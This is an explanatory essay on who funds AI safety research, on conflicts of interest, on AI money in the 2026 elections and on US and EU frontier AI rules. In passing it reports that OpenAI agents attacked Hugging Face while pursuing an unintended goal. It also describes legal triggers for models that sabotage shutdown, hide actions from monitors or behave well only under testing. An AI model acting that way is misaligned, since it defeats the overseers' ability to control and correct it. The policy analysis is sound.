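After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. This doesn't show that Redwood got anything wrong, but anyone who would rather trust independent specialists than companies or officials needs to know who pays those specialists.

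Donors usually give the money to a grant-maker, whose staff choose the projects. The grant-maker pays for research groups, training programmes and policy fellowships, and some of the people who work or train there go on to advise governments.

### From Musk's gift to a profession

In 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, an early example of private funding for AI safety. The Institute invited applications, and that July it announced about $7 million in grants to 37 projects, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Several teams, including some at Berkeley and Oxford, studied how an AI system could learn what people want by watching them. A Carnegie Mellon group worked on systems that explain their decisions. MIRI received a grant for its mathematical research, and other grants funded work on autonomous weapons, AI's economic effects and a policy research centre at Oxford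 and Cambridge. Even this first big gift therefore paid for policy advice as well as engineering, and some of it funded work on dangers much nearer than superintelligence.

Coefficient then did more than anyone to turn AI safety into a profession. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), by Alexander Berger, describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a summer training programme that some students were running as a side project. Its first course had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security. Berger writes that alumni make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes.

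The grant-maker Coefficient Giving recently hired Caleb Watney as its first managing director of public policy, to lead its work on American AI policy and its relations with government.

### How much is there?

The best overview of this funding is the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people looking for grants. Many of its figures are guesses based on public information, and it counts some money twice because funders give to one another.

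| Funder (main donors, where known) | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (Moskovitz and Tuna) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy (wealthy donors it advises) | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Jaan Tallinn) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences (Eric and Wendy Schmidt) | $10 million | $20 million |
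| OpenAI Foundation (shares in OpenAI) | $0 | $250 million |

These six gave roughly $535 million in 2025, three quarters of it from Coefficient. The forecast for 2026 is about $1.75 billion, but it is uncertain. In March Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically this year, because its staff were spending time building new organisations that could use more money later. His figures cover only technical safety research, where Coefficient's grants rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. AI isn't Coefficient's largest cause. It has committed $4.5 billion to global health programmes from 2026 to 2028, according to Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*.

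The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns 26% of OpenAI, could become the largest funder. Its stake was worth around $130 billion in March, and the foundation has pledged $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", which includes making models safer, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports. In 2024 it paid out only about $7.6 million. Wojciech Zaremba, who is in charge of the resilience money, co-founded OpenAI.

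Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the opening valuation of $1.5 trillion, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. That is far more than anyone has ever spent on AI safety, but most of it may go elsewhere because charities for global health and animal welfare also hope for a share. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their stock until next spring.

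Government programmes are small by comparison. In July 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with about £15 million to fund research grants on keeping AI systems under control. The project also had private-sector partners, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

Companies spend far more on AI itself. Tuna speaks of "hundreds of billions of dollars going into making AI more capable" in Forbes India's *Change agents*. Even if the figure were only $200 billion, the $1.75 billion expected from the funders in the table would be less than 1% of it. The comparison is a little unfair, because companies spend most of that money on chips and buildings, while safety research mostly needs salaries. It also leaves out the companies' own safety teams. But it gives some idea of how easily a company can outbid a non-profit for a researcher. Berger complains that people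 he tries to recruit could earn millions a year at the big AI companies.

### Why rely on donors at all?

Donors paid for this work when nobody else would. A company that makes its own product safer has a better product to sell, but general research on controlling AI helps its competitors just as much. Governments had little reason to pay in 2015, when hardly any voters cared and most experts thought the danger was remote. Coefficient began funding the field seven years before ChatGPT. Without that money, governments would probably have had far fewer trained people to hire when they set up safety institutes in 2023.

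Donors can also fund work that the AI industry dislikes. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Yet the funder bulletin lists speed limits on AI development, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches among his priorities. A company is unlikely to fund a campaign for laws that would stop its own products, and a government agency usually can't fund campaigns.

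Neither point shows that the donors chose well. To their credit, they were early to fund work on a danger that many experts now take seriously, but they could be right about the size of the problem and still be wrong about which research will solve it.

### The case against the donors

The most obvious objection is that there are so few funders. If Coefficient loses interest in a line of research, its supporters have few other funders to turn to. A researcher who thinks Coefficient is badly wrong about AI therefore has a good reason to keep quiet.

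Many of the funders and grantees also share a philosophy, effective altruism, which urges people to give wherever a donation will do the most measurable good. Some members of the movement concluded long ago that preventing an AI catastrophe was among the best options. The movement also has close links with Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. In early 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruist conference, over twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. Transformer discloses there that Coefficient is its main funder.

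Shared beliefs can bias a field even if every researcher in it is honest and nobody changes their mind for money. Donors can fund people who already think the question is important, without telling them what to find, and those people train the next group. A legislator who asks "the experts" will then hear from more people who fear catastrophe than she would have if other donors had paid. The same can happen in journalism. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that a Silicon Valley non-profit close to the safety movement is paying for coverage of AI.

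The financial ties are harder to interpret. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic was worth an estimated $500 million in mid-November 2025, according to Forbes India. He and Tuna had moved it into a non-profit vehicle early that year, partly, Tuna said, to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Coefficient has since promised future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that buys mosquito nets (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026). So if Anthropic does well, the couple's causes will benefit financially, but the couple won't. Someone who cares a great deal about malaria could still find it hard to be impartial about a company whose shares will pay for mosquito nets.

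This problem is about to grow. Berger told an interviewer that AI wealth could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Stan's article concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on how highly the market values them. If the companies prosper, their critics can hire more staff. A grant-maker hoping to advise newly rich Anthropic employees also has a reason to soften its criticism of Anthropic.

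Voters can't remove a foundation's trustees the way they can remove a senator. In *Gilded Giving 2026*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) estimate that American taxpayers subsidise up to 73 cents of every dollar an ultra-wealthy person gives to charity, because of the tax the donor avoids. They work for a left-wing institute partly funded by foundation grants, and they are writing about big philanthropy in general. On their figures, the public pays for much of the grant money that goes to AI safety but has no say in who gets it.

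The direction of any bias is hard to predict. Ties to Anthropic might make researchers less critical of the company, while a career in AI safety might make them exaggerate the danger. Researchers who compared large numbers of medical trials found that studies sponsored by a manufacturer reached conclusions favourable to its product more often than other studies did. It is therefore reasonable to suspect bias in AI safety research too, but nobody seems to have made a similar comparison there, so the size of the effect is unknown.

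### The fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit with Open Philanthropy as a major funder, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics told Politico that the network was drawing Washington's attention away from present harms and towards speculative catastrophes. They also worried that the licensing rules some of its members favoured would benefit the leading AI companies, with which Open Philanthropy had ties.

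Horizon and Open Philanthropy disputed this, saying that Horizon was independent and promoted no particular policy, and that its donor didn't choose the fellows or decide where they worked. Defenders could add that outside groups had been paying for science fellows in Congress since the 1970s, because congressional offices can rarely afford specialists. Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund another group of AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Any concern that a donor's money compromises fellows surely applies to money from these companies too.

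Politico established that the fellows had access, but it is much harder to tell whether they changed anything. Congress passed no major AI law during that term, so there is little to trace back to them. The reply about who chose the fellows is also weaker than it sounds, because a donor doesn't need to pick individuals if the programme attracts people who share the donor's concerns. The arrangement would worry people less if Congress paid for its own advice, as it did through the Office of Technology Assessment until it closed that office in 1995.

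### Company money in the universities

Critics who dismiss safety researchers because of their donors could raise the same objection to many other computer scientists. *The Grey Hoodie Project*, by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares big technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. It examined the careers of computer science professors at four leading universities. The large majority had at some point taken funding or an award from a big technology company or worked for one, as Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recount in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*.

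That test is broad enough to count a professor who received one small award from Google many years ago. Technology companies also hire so many computer scientists that the share would be high even if the money had never changed an opinion. An equally broad test would count many safety researchers as having ties to Coefficient. Still, the finding shows that working at a university doesn't make someone independent of the industry.

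In 2024, seventeen academics published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that the more a policy commits a government, the stronger the evidence for it should be. Casper and colleagues found that five of them had company positions that the article didn't mention. One was a vice-president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI or data companies, including World Labs, Together AI and Databricks. In October 2024, a note was added to the article that several authors had "unlisted affiliations", but the note didn't name them.

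Most of these jobs were public knowledge and easy to look up, but a busy congressional aide who reads an article signed by professors has no reason to check. The omission makes the article a poor example of disinterested academic advice. It doesn't make the argument wrong, and twelve of the authors had no such undisclosed position.

### The 2026 elections

In the 2026 elections, AI money went directly to politics, on both sides. Public First, which wants stricter oversight of AI, and Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules, each ran a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the spending and the results:

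| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Best-known backers | Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the investor Marc Andreessen |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled |

Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First's main committee had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The charge of self-interest applies to donors on both sides, since the largest known donor to the campaign for regulation was a company that the regulation would cover, and one of the largest donors against it was the president of a competitor.

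Leading the Future's better record doesn't show that it had more influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. The most informative contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. After the win, OpenAI's employees protested so strongly that Brockman, who had already given Leading the Future $25 million, dropped plans to give another $25 million.

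After the primaries both networks pulled back. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis of federal records by The Intercept, which found that the networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general elections. One exception was South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). NDTV Profit puts Leading the Future's part at just over $4.1 million. Graham lost, although Trump had won the state by 18 points.

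The money also did not always win candidates' support for the funders' positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed the kind of state AI rules that its funders oppose. Even so, its spending may matter more in Congress than it did at the polls. A bill must pass both chambers and needs 60 votes in the Senate, so an industry that wants no law needs only a few well-placed allies to block one.

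These sums look small compared with other political spending. Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election, over 40 times what he gave for safety research in 2015, though he had many interests besides AI.

### What would make the money matter less?

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. Berger mentions in a footnote to his letter that his wife works for MATS, which his organisation funds, so readers can judge for themselves whether that matters. By contrast, Leading the Future has a non-profit arm that can run advertisements about AI without naming its donors. But disclosure only shows that there may be a bias, not how large it is, and it helps very little if all the available experts have the same donor.

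A wider range of funders would help with that, provided their views differ. Lightcone Commons, a new fund announced in 2026, draws on Tallinn, Moskovitz and others who already fund much of the field. Anthropic's new millionaires will add many more donors, but a lot of them will probably share the existing donors' views. The field would gain more from a few funders who doubt that catastrophe is likely and would pay good researchers to test the claim.

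Legislators can ask what public money bought, a kind of accountability that private money lacks. But governments also have their own interests. A minister who hopes AI companies will build data centres in her country may not welcome a public institute's finding that their models are unsafe.

The most important safeguard is to have someone other than the company choose its auditor. No public body appoints the auditors under the White House accord, and an auditor who wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the economists assigned auditors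 at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people re-measure some emissions. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

Congress could copy most of this design. Frontier developers would pay a levy into a common fund, and a public body would use it to assign an evaluator to each model. Re-measurement would be the hard part, because a second team can check a chimney's emissions with a meter but has no equally dependable instrument for a model that may behave differently under test. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and if several of them depend on grants from Coefficient, random assignment would make them independent of the companies but not of their shared donor.

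## How heavy are the rules that exist or are proposed?

No American law assigns auditors to AI companies in that way, and none requires frontier developers to ask permission before releasing a model. Current state laws mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Bills in Congress go much further, and one senator wants prison terms for people who build superintelligence. Many of these laws and bills borrow from a California bill that failed in 2024.

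### The bill California's governor vetoed

SB 1047, written by then state senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to protect the model's weights, keep the ability to shut it down and write a safety protocol. The strictest provision would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year. The state's attorney general could have sued over violations. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation.

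Supporters, including Hinton and Bengio, thought the bill required little more than the companies had already promised to do. After the legislature softened the text, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI said that such rules should come from Congress. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared that developers might stop publishing model weights to avoid liability for uses they couldn't control. The final text partly addressed this by requiring a shutdown only for copies under the developer's control and by shifting responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million on modifying a model.

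Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected mainly that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it would miss smaller ones that might be just as dangerous and burden large ones used for harmless tasks. Any computing threshold has this weakness, yet a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. SB 53 left out SB 1047's ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, so that ban was probably a bigger reason for the veto than the threshold was.

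### Disclosure in California and New York

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Every company covered by the law must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers.

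Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework, so the law mostly holds it to promises it chose to make. The company can weaken those promises if it publishes and explains the change. In February, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and nothing in the law prevented that. But a company can no longer quietly ignore its published plan.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties also start at $500 million in revenue. Developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $600 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is about 0.17% of that revenue, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine.

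### Audits in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state measure to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It sorts companies that have trained a model above 10^26 operations into three tiers, using their totals over the previous three years:

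- Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must also register, publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire an "independent verification organisation", licensed by the Commerce Department, which reports at least every six months.

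The annual auditor checks only whether the company followed its own framework, while the verification organisation has the harder job of judging whether the framework is good enough. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Somebody must therefore weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of many deaths, and the bill gives the first judgement to a private body.

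The company chooses and pays that body, as the factories in Gujarat once did. To limit this conflict of interest, the bill requires the body to prove its independence from the AI industry, and the body can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to be too dangerous. But people harmed by such a model could sue the body only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Companies that break the reporting or audit rules face penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, so a long delay could bring a far larger penalty than California can impose.

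The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, Congress will have to change the law to cover it.

Trahan is rewriting the bill. She published a summary of the new version on 19 November, but her office had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, and that Obernolte hasn't signed on to the changes. The July bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November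 and a floor vote in December. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January dies, and its sponsors have to start again.

### Who could stop a model?

The European Union has the strongest power of this kind in force. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if the developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. That is a tenth of the American threshold, and there is no revenue test. The developer must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can require a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, which are separate from these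 duties.

The FRONTIER Act would let the American Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The Secretary could order an immediate suspension of up to 45 days based on a preliminary finding. The company could demand a hearing, but courts could consider only constitutional claims against the order until the Secretary made it final. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

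Anthropic circulated a rival draft in October. Its harm threshold is almost the same, but the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). No other federal agency could suspend one. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

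The main difference is that under the FRONTIER Act the company has to stop and then argue, while under Anthropic's draft the government has to argue its case first. Anthropic's draft protects a company from a careless or vindictive official, but it is slower, which would matter a great deal if hundreds of agents were already spreading through other people's computers. It is also narrower than the law Amodei asked for at the end of November, which would let officials block a model over an unacceptable risk to society.

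The AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, sets a much lower threshold for government action. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Department of Homeland Security could act if unintended AI behaviour caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It could also act before anyone was hurt, for instance if a model sabotaged an order to shut down or hid its actions from monitors. Developers would have to keep the technical means to slow or disable their models. The department would have to make its order proportionate to the danger, so it might begin by cutting off some users or reducing the model's computing power.

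Whether officials could have acted on the attack on Hugging Face depends on which of these triggers applied. The attack alone did too little damage to meet the harm threshold in the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, although officials could have argued that the same agents were about to do something worse. Officials could probably have acted under the Kill Switch Act, because the agents were pursuing a goal their developer never intended. The FRONTIER Act would still have required a report within 72 hours, because it counts loss of control as a critical safety incident.

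Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of a SAFE AI Act in November. An outline can leave the details of thresholds and penalties for later, and those details decide how heavy such a law is. (Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal with the same name, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead the testing of AI models, Crowell & Moring explain.)

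The American government can stop a model even without an AI statute. American export controls cut off access to two Anthropic models from 12 June until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The Institute for Law & AI argues that using powers never designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company, is a serious problem that Congress should fix. The FRONTIER Act would do so by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In that respect, a bill that looks heavy would give companies some protection they lack today.

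### Testing before release

An emergency power lets a company release a model unless officials object, while compulsory testing makes the company wait. For now, federal review is voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to give agencies access to a model for up to 30 days before its wider release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, according to Mondaq.

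The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require the Department of Energy to test every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and couldn't release the model unless it complied, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Violators would face steep daily fines. Developers would have to comply with the tests rather than pass them, so the bill would mainly ensure that the government sees a model before release and learns enough to propose permanent rules. Another proposal, the American AI Security Act, provides for a 30-day evaluation before release.

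A thirty-day review leaves time for many standard tests, but it may not catch a model that behaves well only when tested. It could therefore delay every model and still miss the most dangerous faults.

### Proposals for a moratorium

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in both chambers. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress sets up an agency to protect the public. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Sanders has also proposed a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops superintelligence.

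The scope of the ban depends heavily on how the bill defines superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut it down. Today's models already help with AI research, and some have broken into other organisations' systems. If meeting one criterion were enough, the ban would cover products that companies already sell. If a model had to meet every criterion, a developer might avoid the ban by changing the model so that it no longer met one of them, for example by making sure it could be shut down.

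Representative Ro Khanna plans a narrower bill. It would prohibit models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place, and impose criminal penalties on company employees who deployed unauthorised systems or disabled safeguards. Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. Outside Congress, the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition and MIRI's proposal for an international halt have many supporters but no legal force.

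### What two companies would have to do

Suppose two developers have each just trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. One has had annual revenue of $600 million for the past three years, and the other, a start-up, has had $20 million. The start-up would need investors to fund the training, because training at that scale can cost more than its annual revenue.

| Rule | Developer with $600 million | Start-up with $20 million |
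|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Published framework, full model reports, regular risk summaries, incident reports | Basic model reports and incident reports, without the $1 million penalty |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Risk assessment, safeguards and incident reports, if it offers the model in the EU | The same |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Model reports and incident reports; also a framework, registration and yearly audit if it has spent $1 billion on AI | The same, with the same condition |
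| AI Kill Switch Act | Means of shutdown, if this model earns $500 million a year and its computing cost over $100 million | Nothing |
| Anthropic's proposal | Risk tests, safety plan, incident reports and outside evaluation, if it earns over $500 million a year from AI | Nothing, unless it spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Federal testing before release | The same |

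The FRONTIER Act's revenue test adds up three years, so the start-up has $60 million, just over the $50 million threshold for the middle tier. The larger company has $1.8 billion, far below the $5 billion needed for the top tier. Both are therefore in the middle tier by revenue, and only their spending can separate them. A start-up that had raised and spent $1 billion would have to pay for a yearly audit, while a company with thirty times its revenue that had spent $900 million would not. That makes sense if spending indicates dangerous capability better than sales do. A company can build a very capable model before it has sold anything.

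The European penalty could be harsh for the start-up. Three per cent of its turnover is only $600,000, so the maximum fine is €15 million, most of a year's revenue. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a small mistake, but the possibility might make investors nervous.

Almost none of these duties would apply if the start-up had trained its model with fewer than 10^25 operations or had built its product on somebody else's model. People who say frontier laws will crush small companies therefore need to say which ones they mean. They have a stronger case against other kinds of AI laws, which cover many more businesses.

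### Which of these are heavy?

The laws in California and New York aren't heavy regulation, because a company that publishes an honest plan and follows it can release whatever it likes. A yearly audit, as in Illinois, adds cost and some embarrassment, but the company still decides what to release. SB 1047 was heavier than all three because it would have made some releases illegal, although the developer would have been the first to judge its own model.

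The proposals of Sanders, Casar and Khanna are clearly heavy regulation, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill comes close because a company must submit to federal testing before it can sell anything. The FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act and the EU's law also count as heavy by the definition used here, since each lets officials halt a model. In an ordinary year, though, they would mean paperwork, audits and tests for a careful developer. How heavy they are in practice depends on how often officials use their power to halt models, which nobody can know from the text. Anthropic's draft barely counts as heavy, because officials could halt a model only if a judge agreed and the danger was both huge and imminent.

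How a law is enforced can matter more than how strict its text is. An agency with five technical staff would rarely dare to halt a product worth billions of dollars, even if the statute allowed it. An official who wanted to punish a company for political reasons might enforce the same statute very aggressively.

### Why pre-emption divides both parties

A federal law could also leave some companies with fewer duties than they have now. The July version of the FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the existing laws SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. If the $600 million company had spent less than $1 billion, it could be freed from publishing a framework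 under California law without having to publish one under the federal law.

Trahan's November version changes the federal law from a maximum standard to a minimum one. States could keep or pass more protective laws, so California could still require the framework.

Republican leaders mostly want a federal limit on how strictly states can regulate AI. In November 2025 Trump said that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The White House argues that states shouldn't regulate AI development because it crosses state lines and affects foreign policy, but that they should keep general laws against fraud and harm to children, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. The industry trade group CCIA estimates that pre-emption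 would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast points out that this estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, so a company that sells AI products nationwide has good reason to complain about the number of laws. It has less reason to complain about frontier safety laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) discusses only three at the state level, and a company that complied with the strictest would have done most of the work needed to comply with the other two.

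Many Republicans also dislike Washington overruling their states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. A president can't cancel state laws by himself, so on 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous.

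Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, proposed HB 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Republican leadership that it flatly opposed the bill and thought no amendment could fix it. HB 286 was a disclosure rule, much lighter than SB 1047, and Utah is one of the most Republican states in the country. The White House therefore can't have been objecting only to heavy regulation or to Democrats' ideas about technology.

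Democrats are divided over what to accept in return. Trahan's first draft with Obernolte, published in June, would have pre-empted state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for binding federal safety rules. Her office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) defended the bargain by pointing out that state attorneys general would help enforce the federal law. According to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI replied that the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". The labour federation AFL-CIO also objected to the pre-emption. The July bill narrowed the pre-emption to three areas but dropped the three-year limit, so it would have lasted indefinitely.

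The election strengthened Trahan's position. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. They can pass a bill with a floor through the House without any Republican votes, but they will need four Republican votes in the Senate to reach 60. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member votes, so Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

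The companies could accept every audit in the FRONTIER Act and still oppose the November version, because it would add federal rules without removing the stricter state ones. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws. But by 30 November Amodei was prepared to let states go further than Congress, so at least one large developer no longer makes overriding state laws a condition of its support.

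## What does regulating too early cost?

Opponents of early AI regulation warn that it will drive products off the market, delay useful inventions, miss the real danger, protect the largest companies and help China. These costs arise in different ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others, though people often group them all as "stifling innovation". Most AI laws are too new to have measurable effects, so much of the evidence comes from Europe's privacy law, American drug approval and nuclear power.

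### Lost products and lost investment

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It requires organisations to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and to document what they do with it. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Their reasoning starts with a developer who launches an app only if its expected revenue *r* exceeds the cost of developing it, *C*₀. The law raises that cost to *C*₁ and cuts revenue by an amount Δ, because targeted advertising becomes harder. The condition for launching changes:

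before the GDPR: *r* > *C*₀
after the GDPR: *r* − Δ > *C*₁

An app with expected revenue between *C*₀ and *C*₁ + Δ therefore never appears. The owner of an existing app instead compares the revenue it still earns with the cost of making it comply, so little-used apps should disappear when the law takes effect.

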